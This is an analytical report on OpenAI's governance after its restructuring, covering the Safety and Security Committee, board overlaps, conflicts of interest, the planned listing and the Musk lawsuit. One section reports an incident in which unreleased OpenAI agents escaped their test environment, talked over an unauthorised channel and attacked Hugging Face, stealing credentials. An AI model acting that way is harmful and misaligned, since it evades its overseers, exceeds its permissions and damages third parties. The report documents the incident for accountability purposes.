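The Foundation's most direct power over the technology belongs to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can require changes and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This lets the Foundation block a decision without first replacing the directors who made it.

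The power to go beyond OpenAI's thresholds matters because the company writes them. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy on when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. According to Not for Private Gain, the newer framework omits a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in fields such as hacking. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework.

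The committee's formal powers have two main weaknesses. Their details are in a written consent from September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. The Foundation's board could also narrow the powers, although it would have to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change.

The other weakness is that the committee may not learn of a safety problem. Its chair may attend meetings of OpenAI Group's board and receives the same safety information as that board, but this clause doesn't entitle the chair to hear about problems that staff don't report to the board. The committee could ask for more under clause 13, which gives the Foundation a right to free services from the company, but only if it knew what to ask about.

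### Safety in the mission statement

The effect of a rule that only the mission counts depends on how the mission is worded. Fortune (2026) traced changes in the wording through OpenAI's tax filings, which used to include the word "safely" in their description of the mission but no longer do. In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI also described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told the magazine that, without an explicit reference to safety in either organisation's mission, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

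The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades OpenAI's compliance with the MOU, goes further and claims that OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. It confuses the description in a tax filing with the mission in the certificate of incorporation, which is the one the MOU preserves. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, found no public change to that mission since the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general also describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

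The new wording therefore probably changed no legal duty. Ebrahim's concern is still partly valid, because a director who believes that faster releases benefit humanity can cite the mission in good faith. But the SSC's powers and the mission-only rule are much more specific than one adverb, and the attorneys general could hold the directors to them.

Similarly, the website's summary suggests that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams after the restructuring, but its longer explanation spreads the closures over about two years, so at least some probably came earlier.

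### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

The Foundation's board had eleven members in November 2026, according to OpenAI. Nine of them also vote on OpenAI Group's board.

| Director | Vote on OpenAI Group's board | Role or background |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Chief executive of Sierra |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Director since before the 2023 crisis |
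| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Joined in March 2024 |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Joined in March 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Retired US Army general |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Infrastructure investor |
| David Vélez | Yes | Joined in July 2026; runs an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Joined in July 2026; runs an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | No, observer | Chairs the SSC |
| Paul Christiano | No, observer | Joined in September 2026; member of the SSC |

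Altman is the only OpenAI founder left on the board. Vélez and Vince both run financial companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers.

Christiano worked on AI safety at OpenAI in its early years and later at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC but only observe the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

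Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board, which both states had required by late October 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and says it came at the last minute, though he joined about seven weeks before the deadline. The wording of the MOU supports a stronger objection. Under it, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and in October 2025 OpenAI itself described this as a director who would "transition" to the Foundation. That suggests an existing director would give up a seat on the company's board, but OpenAI added a newcomer, so nobody had to leave. Delaware's version asks only for two directors without a seat on the company's board, so Christiano clearly satisfies it.

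A newcomer with relevant expertise may also be a better choice than a colleague who has already helped run the company. But he and Kolter are only two of the eleven directors.

### What two votes can change

| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed if all vote | Kolter and Christiano's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint or remove a director of OpenAI Group | 11 Foundation directors | 6 | 2 |
| Consent to a change in the company's mission | 11 Foundation directors | 6 | 2 |
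| Approve an ordinary contract or product | 9 Group directors | 5 | 0 |
| Dismiss the chief executive | 8 Group directors who are not employees | 6 | 0 |

On the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano can decide a vote only when the other nine directors split five to four. If the nine split six to three, the six are a majority whatever Kolter and Christiano do. The nine could also meet without them, since six directors are a quorum under Delaware's default rule.

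They have more influence on the SSC. On a committee of five, for example, they would need only one more vote to halt a release. Their independence also matters most there, because a halt can cost the company a great deal of money.

Their absence from the company's board matters most if the directors ever want to dismiss Altman again. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, that dismissing the chief executive has required two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors since October 2025. Before then, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. The company has eight non-employee directors, so three can now block Altman's dismissal.

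On paper, the Foundation has a way around this. Suppose four of the eight directors want to dismiss Altman. They are two votes short on the company's board, but on the Foundation's board they would have a majority of six out of eleven if Kolter and Christiano joined them. The Foundation could then replace two of Altman's supporters on the company's board, which would provide the six votes out of eight needed to dismiss him. This would be much slower than the written vote of November 2023 because the two directors would have to be replaced first, and Altman would probably have plenty of time to respond.

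Christiano's arrival may also have made it easier for the Foundation to bargain with the company. When most directors have a conflict, Delaware's protection requires a committee of two directors without one. Before Christiano joined, Kolter could not have formed that committee alone if a court decided that a seat on the company's board disqualified a director.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on the company's board do learn more about its work, and the directors of 2023 badly lacked information. But Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without a vote, which suggests that the Foundation could have kept directors informed without giving nine of them duties to the company's shareholders.

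Not for Private Gain also warns that if most of the nine directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft but do little for the mission. The MOU's remedy is annual training on the directors' separate duties, taught by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

### Deals with companies the directors own

The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of "a pattern of self-dealing", based on evidence from Musk's lawsuit. It describes three relationships:

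- **Cerebras**, a chip company, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the MOU. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in it.
- **Helion**, a nuclear fusion company, has been discussing power sales to OpenAI. Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion.
- **Sierra**, an AI company run by Taylor, is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". The website gives no amount for this partnership.

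It also cites press coverage of a court filing that put Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. His stake in Helion accounts for most of that.

These facts establish conflicts of interest, but not that the prices were unfair or that conflicted directors approved the deals. Direct testimony supports only one recusal. Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman did not vote on a proposed Helion contract. The website does not show who approved the Cerebras contract, whether Altman and D'Angelo abstained, or what another supplier would have charged. OpenAI could have approved the contract without them, because at least five of the company's other current directors were already on the board.

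Cerebras is the most serious of the three cases because OpenAI has signed the contract and the sum is large. If $2 billion of the $20 billion were an overpayment, the Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group, would bear roughly $500 million of the loss. Someone who owned 1% of Cerebras would gain about $20 million before tax.

Altman and Brockman have different incentives. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion at the time of the trial, or about 3.5% of the $852 billion valuation reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). As a shareholder in OpenAI, he would lose about $70 million of that $2 billion, so he would come out ahead only if he owned more than 3.5% of Cerebras. Altman reportedly has no equity in OpenAI, so he has no such loss to offset his gain. A chief executive with no shares in the company can therefore be more conflicted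 in deals with his other companies than one who has shares, even though he may look less conflicted.

The Foundation's consent rights offer little protection here because they cover sales but not purchases. Kolter and Christiano have no vote on a supply contract. The main protection is the MOU's requirement that independent directors make up most of the company's board. An independent director must not be an employee or have a relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides whether a relationship could do so.

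If only employment counted, eight of the nine directors would be independent. A stricter test might also exclude Taylor because of Sierra, D'Angelo because of Cerebras, and Vélez and Vince because their companies are customers. That would leave Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi and Seligman, one short of a majority. OpenAI can comply only if at least one of the four directors with business ties counts as independent. This is plausible, because buying ChatGPT for a bank is a much weaker tie than owning part of a supplier. But the directors judge one another's independence, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

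The MOU also requires the company to have audit, compensation and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees existed or of who sat on them.

### Has the safety committee used its powers?

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said that its requests for more data had also held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve management's decisions. But he did not identify the models or say how long the delays were, and there is no public example of the committee stopping a release that management wanted.

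OpenAI has since delayed models for safety reasons without publicly crediting the SSC. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had critical hacking abilities. It slowed the model's development under its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it decided not to release a version called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The SSC may have been involved in either decision, but neither is a known use of its veto.

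The committee faced its hardest test so far when unreleased models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and around 700 of them joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

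OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to stop this. Some noticed agents communicating on a message board as early as May but did not understand why it mattered. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched the fault and resumed hacking tests three days later. OpenAI's monitors for reading its models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved.

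A power to halt releases would not have prevented any of this. The SSC also oversees development, so it could have required better monitoring or a pause in testing, but only if it knew there was a problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee could be excused for not knowing at first that OpenAI's models were behind the attack, because the company itself took about a week to realise this. The decisions to continue testing in June and July are harder to excuse, since staff made them after seeing something go wrong.

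OpenAI gave the SSC oversight of its investigation. It also paused some training for two weeks and announced new security rules, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Christiano joined the committee on 9 September. His expertise should help, but the SSC's members are part-time directors, and it has no publicly known dedicated staff. The Foundation could ask the company for staff under clause 13 of the MOU. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this provision when it claims that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

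### What outside authorities have done

The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four official responses in 2026. The authorities involved can do quite different things about OpenAI's board.

| Authority | Subject | Power over the Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | The Hugging Face attack | Can sue to enforce the MOU and the directors' charitable duties |
| House Oversight Committee | Conflicts of interest at OpenAI | Can demand documents and hold hearings |
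| Ten state attorneys general | Altman's business interests | Asked the securities regulator to examine them before the share listing |
| Federal Trade Commission | Safety incidents, privacy and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | None directly; it enforces consumer law against the company |

California's inquiry, announced in early September, matters most for the Foundation. The attorney general could ask whether the SSC did its job and whether the Foundation's directors should have removed anyone from the company's board. The state can also demand information at meetings the MOU already requires. Senior company managers must be available for these meetings at least quarterly, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. Neither OpenAI nor the state has published what they discuss there.

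The House inquiry and the letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are more likely to produce disclosure than to change who controls OpenAI. Disclosure would still be useful, because outsiders cannot judge the Cerebras contract without knowing its terms and who approved it. A company that sells shares to the public normally has to disclose significant deals with its directors and executives.

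The MOU also requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. This is a real gain because Delaware does not require ordinary public benefit corporations to make such reports public. But the board decides what to report, as Ebrahim (2026) notes of benefit corporations generally. Not for Private Gain asked for the first report, due around the end of October 2026, to describe each use of the SSC's powers and how directors deal with their two sets of duties.

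### The planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026 without setting a date. It said a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. In September, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Altman would not rush. In November, Brockman thought the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (UA.News). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest reported target, the first half of 2027, and reports that OpenAI is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more but found too little interest.

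A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Public investors could buy ordinary shares, but the Foundation would still choose the directors through its Class N shares. Issuing any new shares with a vote on directors would normally require the Foundation's consent.

Selling shares would reduce the Foundation's protection against the two-thirds vote to remove a director. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at the $852 billion valuation. If the Foundation had 26% before that round and bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 22%. Opponents of a director would then need 86% of the other shares, down from 90%. This is still a very high share, and probably harder to reach with thousands of small investors than with a few large ones.

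If OpenAI went public, its shareholders could sue more easily. Under Delaware law, shareholders can challenge how a public benefit corporation balances profit and public benefit only if together they own at least 2% of its shares, or about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's March valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Investors could sue directors for neglecting the mission or for neglecting profits. The mission-only rule should protect directors from suits over profits on safety matters, but the boundary of "safety and security" is undefined and could become the subject of expensive lawsuits.

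Stock exchange rules may not make the board more independent. American exchanges generally don't require a company to have a majority of independent directors if one shareholder controls the election of directors, as the Foundation does. The MOU's independence requirement would then remain the main one.

Not for Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing. If OpenAI's bankers or new investors asked for weaker Class N rights, the Foundation would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing. Six of the Foundation's eleven directors could then approve the change, and nine of the eleven would also be directors of the company seeking the listing.

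## Musk v. OpenAI and the question of who can enforce a charity's purpose

In August 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in Oakland, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business for private gain. Musk had left OpenAI's board more than six years earlier. He had to show that he had legal standing to sue before a court would consider whether the charity had strayed from its purpose.

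### Who may sue a charity's board

Shareholders can sue when a company's directors misuse its money. A charity has no shareholders, so the law leaves these suits mainly to the state's attorney general. In California, until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, the legal duty to use donated assets only for the charitable purpose they were given for.

In 1964, the California Supreme Court expanded the group that can enforce a charity's purpose to include its trustees. The case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, began when a minority of a college's trustees sued the majority for abandoning osteopathic medicine. According to a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, published by FindLaw, the court reasoned that leaving enforcement to one public office had practical problems, and that trustees were few and already responsible for the charity's affairs.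 The court still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public.

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists the people who may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the charity itself, or a member acting on its behalf
- its officers and directors
- anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, including a right to get them back
- the attorney general
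- a "relator", meaning a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue for the state

Everyone else can only ask the attorney general to act. The consumer group Public Citizen did this repeatedly, as it describes in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also relies mainly on its attorney general to enforce a charity's purpose. The state's corporate law lets members sue on a corporation's behalf, but OpenAI's bylaws recognised only the directors as members, so nobody else could sue this way.

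A dissenting director is one of the few insiders who can take a charity's board to court, but a board that chooses its own members can remove that director. California's Supreme Court reduced this problem in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), which lets a director who sues while in office continue the case after losing the seat. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley might have used that rule in November 2023, but only if they had sued before leaving OpenAI's board.

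### How a former donor got into court

Musk asked California's attorney general to make him a relator, and the office refused in April 2025. In a letter quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the office explained that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use". The suspicion was reasonable, because he had offered $97.4 billion for those assets two months earlier. Musk replied that the office had misunderstood both his claims and the investors behind his bid, according to the case timeline in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The office declined to reconsider in June, as MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports.

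The refusal did not end the case, because Musk was also suing in his own name as a donor. American law used to bar donors from bringing such suits. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, ruled out suits by the person who created a trust (the "settlor"), but the 2012 edition allows them.

In 2005, a California court had already let a donor's suit to enforce the terms of a gift proceed. The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that would send the money to another medical school if UCLA broke the conditions, and sued because UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, relied on this decision and the newer Restatement. She held that Musk could sue both as the settlor of the alleged trust and because he had a special interest in its enforcement.

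OpenAI argued that California's list of permitted plaintiffs did not apply to a Delaware corporation. The judge disagreed because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, operated mainly there and allegedly broke its duties there. By her reasoning, a lab cannot avoid California's rules on who may sue just by incorporating elsewhere.

OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given the money directly. Most of his roughly $38 million went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The sponsor owns the money and can legally ignore the donor's recommendations about where to send it. OpenAI cited a case in which a donor to such a fund was not allowed to sue the sponsor over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's case was different because he was suing the charity that received the gift from the fund, and was relying on a right to advise that he had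 used. A contrary rule would have barred many large donors from court, since wealthy people often give this way.

These rulings helped Musk, but they are one trial judge's reading of state law. No appeals court has reviewed them, and other judges do not have to follow them.

### The refusal to stop the restructuring

Musk had asked for an injunction to block OpenAI's conversion until the trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. A plaintiff who wants an injunction normally has to show that he will probably win. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she said that whether Musk's gifts had created a trust was a "toss-up". Lovely points out in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that no contract or gift agreement recorded any restrictions. The founders' emails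 were "highly suggestive", the judge wrote, but other evidence implied that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself.

The judge was much more receptive to the public interest in the case. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) quotes her view that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm". She offered an early trial on the charity claim and put the other claims aside. The prospect of that trial may have contributed to OpenAI's decision two months later to keep the nonprofit in control, but the suit's effect is hard to separate from that of the attorneys general.

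### What Musk had to prove

Three claims reached the jury. Good Morning America (2026) lists two by Musk against OpenAI, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the third was against Microsoft. Musk's fraud claims had also survived the January 2026 ruling, but Good Morning America does not list them among the claims at trial.

To prove **breach of charitable trust**, Musk had to show that he had meant to create a trust, that it covered identifiable property, that it had a charitable purpose and that OpenAI had broken the trust's terms. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. A donor who gives a hospital $1 million to spend as it likes cannot later object that it bought a car park, but a donor who gives the money for cancer research can. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were of the general kind. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay a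 nonprofit and that it be open source.

OpenAI replied that Musk's conditions only repeated the charity's existing purpose. The judge thought they could still create a trust, just as a gift for medical research can even when the recipient is a research hospital. The trial would decide whether Musk had actually attached them. The open-source condition looks weaker than the other, because in 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the lab need not share its science, and Musk answered "Yup."

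To prove **unjust enrichment**, Musk had to show that the defendants had received a benefit at his expense and kept it unjustly. This claim did not depend on a trust. Musk argued that the defendants had broken an implied agreement with him about his donations.

To prove aiding and abetting, Musk had to show that Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaching its duties and gave it substantial help. The claim requires actual knowledge, not "a hunch that something fishy was going on", though circumstantial evidence can prove it. Musk's best document was an early 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In February 2022, Altman sent Microsoft restructuring plans that aimed in part to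 remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

The email shows that Microsoft's executives saw the tension with donors' expectations, but it is weaker evidence that they knew of a legal duty to Musk. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft stated that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else, and its tax application disclosed no agreement with Musk.

### The money and the other remedies

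Musk wanted the defendants to give their gains to OpenAI's charitable arm and wanted Altman removed from the board, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). He also demanded that Altman and Brockman leave their jobs and that all equity in the for-profit company return to the nonprofit, De Vynck reports in *All of Musk's claims in lawsuit against OpenAI rejected in federal trial*. A month before the verdict, the judge doubted that she had the authority to grant the relief he requested, according to Atkins's *'Constantly Shifting'* (2026).

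His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. The US District Court, Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists the four things Wazzan relied on:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for him in the founders' 2017 share table
- his current stake in xAI, his own AI company
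- his contributions other than money

The estimate came to $134 billion, about 3,500 times what Musk had donated. The method seems generous to him, since most of OpenAI's computing and all of its commercial products came after he left. It also used the majority stake he had failed to obtain in 2017 to measure what others owed the charity. Gonzalez Rogers still refused to exclude the estimate before the trial, because such objections affect how much weight an estimate deserves, not whether an expert may present it.

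Someone who aids a breach is liable for the breach itself, so Musk could claim the profits on any Microsoft investment that contributed to the breach. Wazzan therefore did not have to work out which of Microsoft's gains came from its own misconduct.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial lasted three weeks. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had wanted control, left when he did not get it, and sued only after starting a competitor.

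The jurors did not learn that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had declined to object to the restructuring. The judge let OpenAI's witnesses mention the negotiations with the two offices but not their outcome, because nobody from either office would testify. Excluding the outcome was fair to Musk, since the attorneys general had applied different legal standards, but it deprived OpenAI of an obvious answer to the charge that it had stolen a charity. The judge also excluded the WilmerHale investigation into Altman's dismissal.

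Neither exclusion affected the result, because the jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time. That question came first on the verdict form, and jurors were to skip the questions about what OpenAI had done if he had sued too late, Mondaq reports. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that every claim was too late. The judge was hearing Wazzan's testimony on remedies without the jury when the clerk interrupted with news of the verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

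The deadlines depended on the type of claim and on when Musk sued. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* reports that Musk added Microsoft to the suit only in November 2024, which is why Microsoft's cut-off date is different.

| Claim | Date of suit | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
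|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 2024 | Three years | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | August 2024 | Two years | August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | November 2024 | Three years | November 2021 |

Musk said he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Some evidence supported his account. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him either how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its intellectual property to the company.

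OpenAI's evidence was stronger. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the company's terms in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. After the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, eleven months before the earliest cut-off, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The test includes what Musk should have discovered, and someone who believes a charity has been captured has good reason to investigate. Musk also testified that he suspected a swindle in 2017, which may have supported his account of OpenAI's motives but weakened his case on timing.

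The verdict was advisory because the claims were for a judge to decide. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and formally adopted it on 20 May. She said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", but it did not determine whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

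### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk promised to appeal, but a party can normally do so only when the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims were still pending. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims the jury had considered, which the rules allow if the judge finds "no just reason for delay". By 10 August the judge had not granted one, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. xAI went to the appeals court over the summer in a different suit, which accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

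An appeal would be difficult because the date when Musk should have known about his claims is a question of fact, and appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on those. He would probably do better to argue that the judge misstated the law on when the time limit for suing begins. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory jury verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, though they make the outcome look more legitimate.

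In their antitrust claims, Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of discouraging investors from funding competitors and of shutting rivals out through exclusive deals for technology and computing. Altman has denied telling investors that they could not also back xAI. In June the judge doubted these claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, but instead of dismissing them she asked for fuller arguments. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive in April 2026, so a court has less to prohibit, but Musk could still seek damages for earlier years.

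OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects, based on Musk's public attacks and his February 2025 offer, which OpenAI calls a sham. In August 2025, the judge let the counterclaims proceed (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025). Musk and xAI formally denied them a year later.

On 1 July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). If the talks fail, Proctor is to help manage the antitrust claims. The talks are confidential and cover all claims without a final judgment. In August those claims still included the charity claim. Musk could therefore give up his appeal for something that benefits xAI and not the charity.

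Musk's companies also have an antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, which concerns ChatGPT's place on the iPhone and not OpenAI's charitable purpose. Apple settled in September, and OpenAI's trial is set for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

### Whether more people should be able to sue

De Vynck reports that after the verdict, Musk complained that the judge had given a "free license to loot charities" to anyone who could hide it for long enough. His complaint is mostly wrong about secret looting, because the limitations period does not start until the donor discovers the problem or has reason to. It has more force when a charity changes gradually and in public. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been challenging a company that had no commercial product, was controlled by the nonprofit, and capped its investors' returns.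 The court might well have found no breach. The deadline for suing had passed by the time a breach was easier to argue.

The attorney general has longer to sue, because California's Government Code allows ten years for suits to enforce a charitable trust. A claim over the 2019 licence could remain open until March 2029 if the ten years began when the nonprofit granted it. But California conditionally agreed in 2025 not to object to the recapitalisation, and a new suit over the licence seems unlikely unless the state learns that OpenAI misled it.

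The best reason to let more people sue is that enforcement depends so heavily on the attorneys general. They have many charities to watch, and California's also had to consider what would happen if a large employer left the state. Musk's suit produced evidence that neither attorney general had published, including Brockman's journal, the founders' share table and the terms of Microsoft's investments. Without the suit, the public would know far less about how OpenAI's board worked.

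The risk is that competitors will use such suits to harm a rival, as Musk's case illustrates. He founded xAI in 2023, sued in 2024 and tried to buy the nonprofit's assets in 2025. Gonzalez Rogers considered xAI highly relevant to Musk's credibility and financial incentives. De Vynck reports that returning all the equity to the nonprofit would have paralysed OpenAI, which depends on outside investors to pay its staff and train its models. A rival can benefit even from a suit it loses if the uncertainty drives investors away.

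However, a rival's motives do not make its accusations false, and few people without a commercial interest could pay for a three-week trial against OpenAI and Microsoft. Courts can limit the danger by sending any money to the charity, as Musk eventually requested, and by refusing remedies that mainly damage a competitor. They have less control over what a private plaintiff accepts in a settlement.

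The relator system deals with that better, because the attorney general chooses who may sue for the state. The office was right to be wary of Musk, but it could authorise a donor or former director with no competing business. California could also let directors sue for a few years after they leave a board. Toner and McCauley knew much more than an ordinary donor about what OpenAI's board had been told, and neither ran a rival lab. Under current rules, they lost the right to start a suit as directors when they left the board.

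## Founder control at FutureHouse, Kyutai and Anthropic

Founders of FutureHouse and Kyutai, two nonprofit labs smaller than OpenAI, started companies in 2025 to sell technology that grew out of the labs' research. No trial has exposed the terms of these deals, as Musk's lawsuit did for OpenAI's, so outsiders have little more than announcements and interviews to judge them by. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has always been a company, but its founders share power with a trust that is supposed to protect a public purpose. Its prospectus explains who votes on what in far more detail than either nonprofit has given.

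### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in San Francisco in 2023 to build an "AI scientist", a system that can read the literature, form hypotheses and analyse data. FutureHouse describes itself as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit with 10 to 20 people, funded mainly by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In May 2025 it opened a platform where researchers could use its AI agents.

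Six months later the founders launched a company, Edison Scientific, to develop and sell the technology. Rodriques and White (2025) wrote in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had approached them, and that users were asking for higher limits than the lab could support. They did not think donations should pay for billing systems and customer support, and they expected a company to raise much more money much faster. FutureHouse would keep its donations for basic research that nobody else would fund.

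That is a good reason for a company to run the service, but it doesn't determine what the company should pay for the technology. The founders were on both sides of the deal, as Ruiz and Hale were in the Northmoor example.

The platform and part of the team moved to Edison. The underlying AI scientist seems to have moved too, at least for commercial use. On its website, FutureHouse describes what "our AI Scientist" can do in a day and says Edison "is now bringing this technology to the world". By June 2026 Edison was offering drug researchers a system called Kosmos, according to a company announcement carried by Fortune (2026). It is unclear how much of Kosmos the nonprofit's donors paid for.

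The main terms are undisclosed:

- whether Edison owns the code and models or has a licence to them
- whether any licence is exclusive, and whether it covers what FutureHouse invents next
- what Edison paid, and whether FutureHouse owns shares in it
- who approved the deal for FutureHouse, and whether they had an appraisal

OpenAI's 2019 licence seems better documented, because most of these details are in the nonprofit's tax return. FutureHouse's return for the period that includes November 2025 is the most likely source of the same details, since American charities have to report deals with insiders.

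FutureHouse promised researchers on its 2026 fellowship programme "full access" to technology built at both FutureHouse and Edison, which suggests that the nonprofit can still use the platform. The offer does not show whether Edison could later withdraw that access or charge for it. The public has a weaker assurance. The founders say Edison is "committed to maintaining a generous free tier", but they did not define "generous", and a company that needs revenue could easily cut the number of free searches and still call the tier generous.

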